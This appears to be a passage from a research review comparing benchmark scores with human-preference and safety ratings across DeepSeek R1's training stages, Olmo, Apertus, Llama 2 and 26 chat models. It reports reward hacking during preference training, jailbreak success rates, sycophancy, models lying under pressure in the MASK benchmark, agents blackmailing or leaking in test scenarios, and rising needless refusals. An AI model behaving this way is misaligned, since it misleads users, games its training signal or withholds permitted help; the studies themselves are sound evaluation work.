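DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero. Their MMLU scores are almost the same, at 88.8 for R1-Zero and 88.5 for V3. On AIME, R1-Zero scored about twice as high as V3, which got 39.2. But V3 scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.7 and 53.6 for R1-Zero. R1-Zero was also worse than the base model at following instructions, scoring 46.6 on IF-Eval compared with 58.6.

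The way DeepSeek ran the preference tests probably exaggerates the gap. The team showed the judge only the summary that follows the reasoning, so that the length of the reasoning would not influence the judgment. Guo and colleagues mention elsewhere that R1-Zero's summaries contained only the final answer. If that was also true on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the judge compared bare answers with GPT-4's full replies, and the low scores partly reflect missing explanations.

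### Faults that a correctness reward does not penalise

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages in the base model's training data. The reward didn't penalize this, so a chain of reasoning that switched language in every sentence got the same reward as one in clear English if both reached the same right answer. If the mixed chains are right slightly more often, training will make mixing more common.

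DeepSeek's first remedy was to fine-tune the base model on a small set of conversational examples, which produced Dev1. To start the set, R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest in the same way, adding a summary of the main steps, and people checked the results.

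Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, 23 higher on Arena-Hard and 25 higher on IF-Eval. Its MMLU score was almost the same, and its AIME score was 19 points lower. Dev1 started from the base model and had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the lower AIME score does not show the loss of an earlier skill, as an alignment tax would. As with the Vicuna model tuned on 3,000 conversations, a small amount of data about how to present an answer greatly raised the preference score.

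The team wanted Dev1 to reason in the first person because users find this more intuitive and engaging, but it acknowledged that the style may also "elicit unwarranted trust from users". The change could therefore win preference votes while leaving users worse off.

The second remedy was a language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek added in the next stage. It equals the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, so a 1,000-word chain with 100 words in another language scores 0.9. To measure the reward's effect, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept language consistency stable, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the output easier to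 read. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores could not reflect any improvement in the reasoning text, because the judge never received it.

### Better reasoning with little change in preference

Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rewards for correctness and consistent language. Its score rose from 59.0 to 74.0 on AIME and from 58.0 to 73.9 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and it gained 153 points on Codeforces. On the preference measures, Dev2 gained 5.7 points on AlpacaEval and lost 3.8 on Arena-Hard.

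On Arena's rating scale, those win rates equal a gain of about 40 points on one test and a loss of about 35 on Arena-Hard, which has only 500 prompts, so the loss could be chance. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning has a limited effect on preference benchmarks, and these results support that conclusion. The LLM judge's verdicts showed no clear preference between Dev1 and Dev2, although a developer who saw only the AIME scores might have expected users to like Dev2 much more.

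For Dev3, DeepSeek had the newly trained model generate solutions to a large set of reasoning problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on both sets. Dev3 beat Dev2 by 6 points on AlpacaEval and by 2 on Arena-Hard. It still scored below V3 on both, although some of the added examples came from V3's own training data. The largest gain was on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, where the score rose from 25.6 to 44.8. The team attributes this gain to new software engineering examples.

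### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

The final stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from Dev3. DeepSeek continued to reward correct answers to reasoning problems and added general requests in the last 400 steps. One reward model scored the answers to these requests for helpfulness, and another scored them for safety.

AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. On Arena's scale, these are gains of about 254 and 235 points, the largest between any two neighbouring rows of the table. MMLU fell from 91.0 to 90.8 and AIME rose by less than 2 points, so neither benchmark reflected the size of the change in preference scores.

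Two other results complicate this picture. IF-Eval rose from 78.1 to 83.3, and the Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029, which put the model ahead of 96.3 per cent of human competitors, up from 92.1 per cent. The IF-Eval gain is not surprising, because DeepSeek had included instruction-following data in this stage and the test, though scored by a program, measures something users want. The programming gain probably came from the continued correctness rewards, which applied to code as well as mathematics.

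None of the five checkpoints was taken at step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, so the table doesn't show the separate effects of the two kinds of reward. But the preference rewards probably caused most of the gain on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, since the earlier reasoning stage had hardly changed either score.

### How much of the gain would people notice?

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, all judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. V3 used the prompt format from Arena-Hard, in which the judge first writes its own answer and then considers whether each reply is helpful, relevant and concise. It judged every pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised. The team kept only pairs with a clear difference and made sure that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

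These precautions reduce position and length bias, but the test is still not independent of the training. The last stage rewarded R1 for qualities that the Arena-Hard judge is instructed to look for, so part of R1's 17-point gain may come from fitting the judge's criteria.

AlpacaEval uses different questions and judge instructions from Arena-Hard, and R1's gain there was at least as large, so the fit to Arena-Hard's wording can't explain all of the improvement. But GPT-4-Turbo judged both tests, and LLM judges share some preferences that people do not have. Training on one language model's judgments could therefore raise the scores another gives without making the answers much better for people.

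On 24 January 2025, within a week of its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on human votes. Arena users did not vote on Dev3, so we cannot tell from their votes how much of R1's appeal came from the last stage of training.

DeepSeek kept the preference training short because more of it led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces fell. Guo and colleagues describe reward hacking as a departure from authentic human preferences. The plot of this run has no human ratings, so it shows only that programming got worse.

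The stage-by-stage table also has no measure of harmlessness. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, but it reports safety tests only for V3, the finished R1 and other companies' models. On 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, GPT-4o judged 25.2 per cent of R1's answers unsafe, compared with 17.6 per cent of V3's. When the testers added jailbreak prompts, text meant to get around a model's safety training, the figures rose to 85.9 per cent for R1 and 36.4 per cent for V3.

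R1 beats V3 on MMLU, AIME, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but was less safe on this test and far easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek's own service adds a filter outside the model that reduces R1's unsafe answers to 8.5 per cent without jailbreaking and 4.3 per cent with it, but anyone can run the open model without that filter.

### Whether later models repeat the pattern

Two later projects published scores for each stage of training, so DeepSeek's result can be checked against them. They are Olmo 3 and a pair of open Swiss models that Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5*. The table shows Olmo's scores on one mathematics benchmark, AIME 2025, and Apertus's scores on another, MATH, which is a set of competition problems.

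| Model and stage | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning, mainly for correctness** | | |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 23.3 to 57.9 | 69.7 to 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, longer training | 72.5 to 78.1 | 74.2 to 69.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 35.2 to 39.7 | 20.0 to 20.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 38.0 to 45.8 | 22.6 to 25.9 |
| **Preference tuning** | | |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 8.2 to 23.3 | 42.2 to 69.7 |
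| Olmo 3 32B Think | 66.2 to 70.7 | 69.1 to 78.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 39.7 to 44.6 | 20.6 to 32.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 45.8 to 52.8 | 25.9 to 59.4 |

The top half of the table shows the same pattern as the step from Dev1 to Dev2. Training for correctness improved mathematics scores every time, but AlpacaEval scores rose only slightly for Apertus and fell for Olmo. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval in the *Olmo 3* tests had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so Olmo's falls of 5 and 10 points are unlikely to be due to chance. AlpacaEval scores changed less for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, falling 2.4 points for the Instruct version and rising 1.5 for the Think version.

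Olmo's losses came even though its reinforcement learning did not reward only correctness. Some prompts were ordinary chat, and an LLM judge scored the answers to them. In a separate experiment, the Olmo team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to follow checkable instructions, and its AlpacaEval score fell as its IF-Eval score rose. Mixing in other tasks, including the judged chat prompts, kept both scores high. Answer length may also matter. The larger Apertus model's chat answers shrank from an average of 367 tokens to 253 during correctness training, and preference tuning brought them up to 495.

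In the bottom half of the table, preference tuning improved mathematics scores in all four cases and raised the larger Apertus model's MMLU score from 72.0 to 77.2, whereas MMLU and AIME scores barely changed in DeepSeek's last stage. The difference is probably due to the preference data. DeepSeek's helpfulness pairs had no reasoning questions, while the Olmo and Apertus prompts included mathematics and code. The Olmo team also built many of its pairs from a strong model's answer and a much weaker model's answer. The preferred answer was then often more correct as well as better written, so training on these pairs could improve both correctness and writing.

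An experiment with Apertus also helps explain R1's rise on IF-Eval. Xu and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning and trained it only on a judge's preferences, with no program checking whether it followed instructions. Its IF-Eval score rose from 80.2 to 86.1, about the same as the 85.8 it reached with correctness rewards.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes another open training recipe, whose last stage is the closest match to DeepSeek's final stage. It trained the model on a reward model's scores. During this stage, the model's score on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. Its scores on AIME and on IFBench, another test of following instructions, changed by at most 1.3 points.

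*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reverses the order, using RLHF before the correctness training. It found that RLHF made answers less wordy and repetitive, which improved reasoning when answer length was limited. Preference training can therefore raise a benchmark score by making answers more concise, without teaching the model any new mathematics.

The smaller Apertus model had one more stage, which trained it on 8,354 safety-related prompts to follow the project's published charter of values. Its score for following the charter rose from 56.8 to 66.7 and its AlpacaEval score from 32.7 to 42.7, while its MATH score fell from 44.6 to 41.4. Both Apertus models refused many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones as preference and charter training went on. Their AlpacaEval scores rose throughout those stages, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the increase in needless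 refusals.

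## Four Llama 2 chat models: 160 benchmarks against human ratings

At DeepSeek and in later projects, benchmark and preference scores often moved independently from one training stage to the next. The two tend to look much more closely related when finished chat models are compared. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of this kind in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, setting 160 benchmark scores against thousands of human judgements of the same four models. They found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and concluded that cheap automatic tests can be "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences".

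### The models, the raters and the benchmarks

The four models were the 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameter chat versions of Llama 2, a family that Meta released in 2023. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, chose Llama 2 because it was a leading open family whose models differed in size but little else.

Paid annotators compared each model with a fixed version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. An annotator read two conversations, one with Llama's replies and one with GPT-3.5's, and rated them on a scale from 1 (Llama strongly preferred) to 7 (GPT-3.5 strongly preferred). The data consisted of 11,291 single prompts with their answers and 2,081 longer conversations. They covered ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as asking how to make minestrone soup or reword a curt note to someone who keeps taking your parking space. At least three of the 2,104 annotators rated each comparison, and the team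 averaged their ratings. Sorting the results by topic gave 55 human scores for each model.

The 160 benchmark scores come from far fewer than 160 separate tests. The researchers counted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, as well as 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appears four times with different scoring rules. The researchers then correlated every benchmark score with every human score, producing 8,800 correlations, each based on four pairs of numbers, one pair per model.

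### Which benchmarks matched the ratings

The average correlation between human ratings and the benchmarks was high in every broad area of conversation. Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations gave similar results. Kendall's is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order.

| Correlation with human ratings | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Highest | Some MMLU subjects (including nutrition, sociology and public relations), some BIG-Bench Hard tasks (including word sorting), HellaSwag, ARC, RACE, PIQA, Natural Questions |
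| Weak or none | ETHOS (detecting hate speech), Kth Sentence, OpenBookQA, COPA, SIQA, most of SciBench (university science problems), most Inverse Scaling tasks |

The second-best predictor of human ratings was Resisting Correction, an exception among the Inverse Scaling tasks. It tests whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its habits, such as repeating a sentence without fixing the mistakes in it. Schaeffer and colleagues find this result sensible, since users want a model that does what they ask. The other Inverse Scaling tasks probably predicted ratings poorly because they came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. If people prefer larger models, a score that falls or fluctuates as models get larger will not track their ratings.

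Five kinds of human rating did not follow the pattern. Ratings for safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty (the last two use prompts meant to draw out harmful or dishonest replies) correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had no clear relation to most of them. The researchers suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. The second explanation does not fit well, because the safety scores here came from human raters. The scores also measure how much raters preferred a model's replies to GPT-3.5's, so a falling score need not mean that the larger Llama models did more harm. Other researchers have tested how safety relates to capability on many more models.

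### Predicting one model's ratings from the other three

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict human ratings from benchmark scores. For each kind of conversation, they fitted a linear formula to three of the models and used it to predict the fourth model's rating. They repeated this, leaving out a different model each time. The predictions were generally close to the true ratings.

The formula had about 150 coefficients but was fitted to only three models, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would have fitted those three perfectly. The usual method picks the set with the smallest coefficients. The fourth model's predicted rating is then a weighted combination of the three known ratings, with weights that depend on how its benchmark scores compare with those of the other models. For example, if the 13-billion-parameter model's scores lie about halfway between those of the 7- and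 34-billion-parameter models, its predicted rating will also be about halfway between theirs.

This works whenever benchmark scores and ratings both rise smoothly with size. A formula using only the number of parameters might have done as well, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. The plots also combine many kinds of conversation. If all four Llama models do well against GPT-3.5 at creative writing and badly at code, guessing the average rating of the other three models would give a high prediction for writing and a low one for code. Both predictions would look accurate without using any benchmark scores.

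The researchers warn against reading too much into these predictions, because they had few models and assumed a linear relation. They also draw no strong conclusions about which benchmarks mattered most in the formula. They argue for continuing the work because a formula fitted to many more models could spare developers much slow and expensive human testing. That argument seems reasonable even on this evidence for a developer releasing one model family in several sizes.

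### What four models can establish

The study has at least 40,000 individual ratings, which makes each model's average fairly precise. But a correlation between models depends on how many models there are. The University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r* puts the threshold for four pairs of scores at 0.95. A weaker correlation, positive or negative, is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The test behind the table, which the University of Sheffield sets out in a statistics workbook, converts a correlation *r* from *n* pairs into

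t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With *n* = 4 and *r* = 0.95, *t* is 4.30, and chance alone produces a value at least that far from zero 5 per cent of the time. If two normally distributed scores are unrelated, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely in a sample of four pairs. One in ten of these correlations will therefore be above 0.8, which most readers would call strong. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly or be exact opposites one time in twelve, and even a perfect Spearman correlation falls short of significance.

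With only four models, about eight of the 160 benchmarks would be expected to pass the 0.95 threshold by chance, even if none were related to a given kind of human rating. Schaeffer and colleagues find it promising that every kind of human rating correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks, but chance alone could produce this result.

The overall direction of the result is still believable, because larger models in a family usually know more and people usually like their answers better. The details are much less certain. ARC and OpenBookQA both consist of multiple-choice questions in elementary science, yet ARC is among the best predictors and OpenBookQA among the worst. The team scored ARC by the letter the model chose and OpenBookQA by the completion, so the gap could come from the scoring or from chance. The study therefore gives developers little basis for keeping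 ARC and dropping OpenBookQA. The negative correlations for safety are no more certain than the positive ones.

In larger samples of models, some benchmarks do track votes closely. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared 13 models' test results with their Arena ratings. Scores on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, had a correlation of about 0.97 with the ratings. With 13 models, a correlation of only about 0.55 is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Picking HotpotQA as the best of many tasks inflates its correlation somewhat, but luck is unlikely to explain a figure that high. Some individual skills tracked the votes more closely than others, and the study attributes the weaker correlations to Arena prompts that seldom require those skills.

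### Why the analysis found three dimensions

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for structure in the whole table of correlations using singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into separate patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. Only three values were above zero, which the researchers took as a sign of three underlying dimensions. They describe the largest as a general ability that most benchmarks and ratings share.

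Four models can never give more than three. To calculate Pearson's correlation, one takes a benchmark's four scores, subtracts their mean and rescales them. The four resulting numbers always add up to zero, so the first three determine the fourth. The same is true of each human score. If A is the table of rescaled benchmark scores (160 rows of four numbers) and B is the table of rescaled human scores (55 rows of four), then the table of correlations is

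C = A Bᵀ.

Each row of A and B has only three numbers that can vary freely, so C can contain at most three independent patterns. Replacing all the scores with random numbers would also have produced three. The paper's appendix gives the maximum as four, so a reader could mistake three for a finding. Spearman's correlation has the same limit. Kendall's has a higher limit because it compares pairs of models, and four models make six pairs. The researchers found four patterns with Kendall's.

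The relative strength of the patterns does depend on the data, and one pattern dominated. This is expected of four models that differ mostly in size, and it only weakly supports a general capability factor, for which larger sets of models provide better evidence. The smaller groupings are hard to interpret. In the strongest pattern, ratings for harmlessness and adversarial dishonesty are grouped with hate-speech detection, which makes sense, but also with the chemistry test from China's university entrance exam, probably by chance.

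### The same tuning at every size

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, explains why they are so alike. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In one part of the preference tuning, Meta had the 70-billion-parameter model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to select the best, and trained on those. It did this only with the largest model, then fine-tuned the three smaller ones on that model's answers. The smaller models learned to answer like the largest, as far as their abilities allowed.

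This makes the Llama 2 models suitable for studying the effects of size but not of tuning. Size probably raised both the benchmark scores and the ratings. The study has no model that improved on benchmarks for another reason, such as extra training on mathematics, and none with the same abilities but a worse conversational manner. So it doesn't show whether the first kind of change would affect the ratings or whether the second would affect the benchmark scores.

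Meta also compared its largest chat model with a model outside the Llama 2 family, GPT-3.5. On about 4,000 prompts, raters preferred Llama 2 on 36 per cent, called 31.5 per cent a tie and preferred GPT-3.5 on the rest. The two were also close on MMLU, where Llama 2's base version scored 68.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0, so MMLU would have been a good guide to the raters' preferences. HumanEval, a programming test, would have been a poor guide, because Llama 2 scored 29.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1. But Meta's prompts included no coding or reasoning, so raters could not notice that weakness. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately. On a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.37 when the models were closely matched and about 0.55 when there was a clear winner.

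### How both results can be true

Suppose a developer makes a base model in three sizes and gives each the same tuning. The benchmark is a percentage, and people rate the answers out of ten. These numbers are invented:

| Size | Benchmark, base | Benchmark, chat | Preference, base | Preference, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 40 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 55 | 55 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Large | 70 | 70 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

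Across the three chat models alone, benchmark scores and human preferences have a correlation of 0.99. But when each chat model is compared with its own base, tuning added four preference points and no benchmark points. Both results are valid because the first comparison varies size with tuning held fixed, and the second varies tuning with size held fixed.

The example amounts to two formulas. Write T = 1 for a chat model and T = 0 for a base model, and let *f* and *g* be functions that rise with size:

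benchmark = f(size)
preference = g(size) + 4T.

T is always 1 among the chat models, so the last term adds the same amount to every rating and doesn't affect the correlation. The researcher would get 0.99 whether that amount was 0.4, 4 or 40. A near-perfect correlation among chat models therefore gives no information about how much tuning matters.

The line fitted to the three chat models can be wrong for a different kind of model. Among the chat models, each extra 30 points on the benchmark goes with one extra point of preference. The line predicts a rating of about 7.0 for a model that scores 70, which is right for the large chat model but four points too high for its base model. Across all six models, the correlation drops to 0.20.

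Unlike in the example, real tuning can also raise or lower benchmark scores. But the example's proportions are plausible. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters added only 0.4 points to Vicuna's MT-Bench score, while tuning added more than 3.

### Ten chat models made from one base

An experiment from autumn 2026 includes both kinds of comparison in one set of real models. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into an assistant. Each agent chose its own data and training methods. The researchers then tested the ten resulting models on 20 benchmarks and in a blind vote modelled on Arena. They measured each model's benchmark progress as the share of the gap it closed between the base model and NVIDIA's own chat version, taking the median over 12 tests.

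Across the ten models, benchmark progress and human ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, above the roughly 0.65 needed for significance with ten models. Model size can't explain this, because every model had the same number of parameters. More likely, an agent that was good at training improved both. The correlation varied widely by benchmark. It was 0.95 for WildBench, where an LLM judge grades chat answers, but only 0.10 for the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten among voters. It reasoned at length and sometimes used up its allowance before writing an answer.

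Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's chat model in the human ratings, after an adjustment for answer length and formatting. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 percentage points, and the correlation between the change in rating and the change in benchmark progress was −0.19. The model trained by DeepSeek's agent gained 172 rating points and 4 points of benchmark progress, as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model trained by MiniMax's agent gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the form the scoring programs could read.

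With only ten models, a correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.7 and 0.5, so Huang and colleagues' result rules out a close link between the two kinds of gain but not a moderate one. Neither measure would have shown the MiniMax agent a third change. Over the same three days, its model's score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

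## Safety benchmarks and general capability across 26 chat models

A model can win more votes while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests, as the one trained by MiniMax's agent did. Developers therefore also publish scores on safety benchmarks, which test for things like bias, truthfulness and moral judgement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, examined how far these scores simply follow general capability. It covered 26 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from a Qwen 1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion. These models are now several generations old, but researchers have repeated parts of the analysis on newer ones.

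### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues first ran every model on 12 standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this, a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model, whether the benchmark is easy or hard.

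The next step, principal component analysis, finds a weight for each benchmark. It chooses the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, so that the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's total is its capability score:

capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + ... + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂.

If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5 on the capability factor. The actual scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This single factor accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores.

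Finally, the team ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scores where needed so that higher always means safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. They report correlations as percentages, so their 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench is 0.787 on the usual scale.

The 70.8 per cent mostly restates how closely the 12 benchmarks agree. If every pair among *b* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

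(1 + (b − 1)r) / b.

The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.675, which means that one factor explains 70 per cent of the variance in scores. Later analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks and cites an earlier figure of 66 per cent for 591 models. These shares are not directly comparable, because using fewer benchmarks is enough to raise the share. With the same average correlation of 0.675, five benchmarks would give 74 per cent. Some skills are also only weakly related to others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though some of its correlations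 rest on as few as five models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that principal component analysis is not a testable model. It produces a first component from any table of scores, even unrelated ones, so finding one does not prove that the models have a single underlying ability. Ren and colleagues' comparison needs only a reasonable summary of each model's performance on standard benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on whether a single underlying ability exists.

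### Which safety scores rise with capability

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Picks the true answer over a popular misconception | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | An LLM judge rates its answers highly | 0.787 |
| Arena | Voters prefer its answers | 0.621 |
| HarmBench (direct requests) | Does not carry out plainly harmful requests | −0.182 |
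| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when a question has no answer | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.886 |

Ren and colleagues included MT-Bench and Arena because many developers treat human preference as a measure of alignment. Both correlate with the capability score about as strongly as ordinary benchmarks do, even though neither contributed to it. For comparison, GSM8K and MATH, two of the 12 benchmarks used to compute the score, have correlations of 0.807 and 0.615 with it.

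More capable models did worse on the tests in the bottom half of the table, much as safety ratings fell when benchmark scores rose among the four Llama 2 models. Of these tests, only WMDP correlates negatively with capability almost by design, because it is a knowledge test with the score reversed. Larger models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, the fault that later led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

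With 26 models, a correlation must be above about 0.39 or below about −0.39 to be statistically significant. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low, so chance could explain their low correlations, including those for HarmBench and BBQ Ambiguous. The sycophancy result is clearer, but the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.38 to −0.84. That range is probably too narrow, because eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5 with similar training.

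Two versions of the same benchmark can give opposite results. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype. Another version supplies the missing information, which turns the question into ordinary reading comprehension. Scores on that version correlate with capability at 0.768. BBQ's creators meant it only as a check on the ambiguous version, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

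### Knowing what is right and tending to do it

Ren and colleagues suggest that the ethics results differ because some tests measure knowledge and others measure propensity, the tendency to act in a certain way. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise that an action is wrong, which a model with more knowledge and better reasoning should do more often. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what a model chooses to do, and a model that knows flattery misleads people may still flatter them.

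They also warn against relying on such a distinction without measuring the correlation, and their results support the warning. On TruthfulQA, the correlation with capability was 0.812 when models chose from a list of answers. When models wrote their own answers, it was 0.328 for truthfulness alone and 0.729 for answers that were both truthful and informative. A model can avoid saying anything false by replying "I have no comment", so the scoring rule matters as much as the kind of test. Instruction-following tests also measure behaviour, but the correlation with capability was 0.578 for IF-Eval and only 0.235 for a test of whether models keep to a set rule during unrelated requests.

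Several of the same researchers later built a test to separate honesty from knowledge, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 1,500 examples is about a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The researchers asked each model about the fact neutrally, several times, to establish what it believed. They then gave it a task with an incentive to state the opposite, such as writing a press statement. A model is accurate if its belief is true, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief.

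Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty. Among the ten models listed in the main results, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the test treats it as having no belief and does not count its statement as a lie. Weak models can therefore look honest because they lack the knowledge to answer consistently. This doesn't undermine the main finding that capable models often make statements that contradict their own consistent answers to the neutral questions.

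### Results from newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 chat models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5 nano and Grok 4.1, on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on the same safety topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The pattern was similar in models released before and after October 2024.

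The unsafe-behaviour group consists of WMDP, a sycophancy test and a test of attitudes linked to advanced AI risks, all of which Ren and colleagues also used. The newer study therefore shows that their result holds for later models, but offers less evidence that it holds for other tests of unsafe behaviour. It also found that BBQ accuracy, averaged over the ambiguous and ordinary versions, follows reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score in recent commercial model releases.

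Results for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, are less consistent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding both (a correlation of −0.44), with capability measured by MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team added 19 more models, and was 0.07 among the new models alone. The change could be due to chance, but the results give little basis for saying that capability makes agents either safer or more dangerous.

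Differences between developers may matter more than differences in capability. Models with similar capability scores often had different safety scores, and within a single developer's models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks averaged only −0.14. The rate of blackmail or leaking ranged from 1 per cent of decisions for OpenAI's o3-mini to 85 per cent for Mistral Large. The sample included only a few models from each developer, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that safety depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

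### Whether preference ratings measure helpfulness or safety

One interpretation of the capability score's correlations with MT-Bench (0.787) and Arena (0.621) is that people mostly prefer more capable models, so benchmark scores are a fair proxy for helpfulness. Training computation supports this interpretation because it had almost the same correlation with both preference measures as the capability score did. Ren and colleagues estimated it for 21 of the chat models, mostly as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

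If the scores are roughly normally distributed, then of two models chosen at random, the one with the higher capability score would have the higher MT-Bench score about 80 per cent of the time and the higher Arena rating about 72 per cent of the time. The capability score is therefore a useful proxy for a rough choice among very different models, but it would be much less reliable among models with similar capability scores.

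Ren and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that preference ratings are a poor measure of safety because a developer can raise them just by making a model more capable. Their own table allows a stronger statement about sycophancy. If A has a correlation of *r* with B, and B has a correlation of *s* with C, the correlation between A and C must lie between

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

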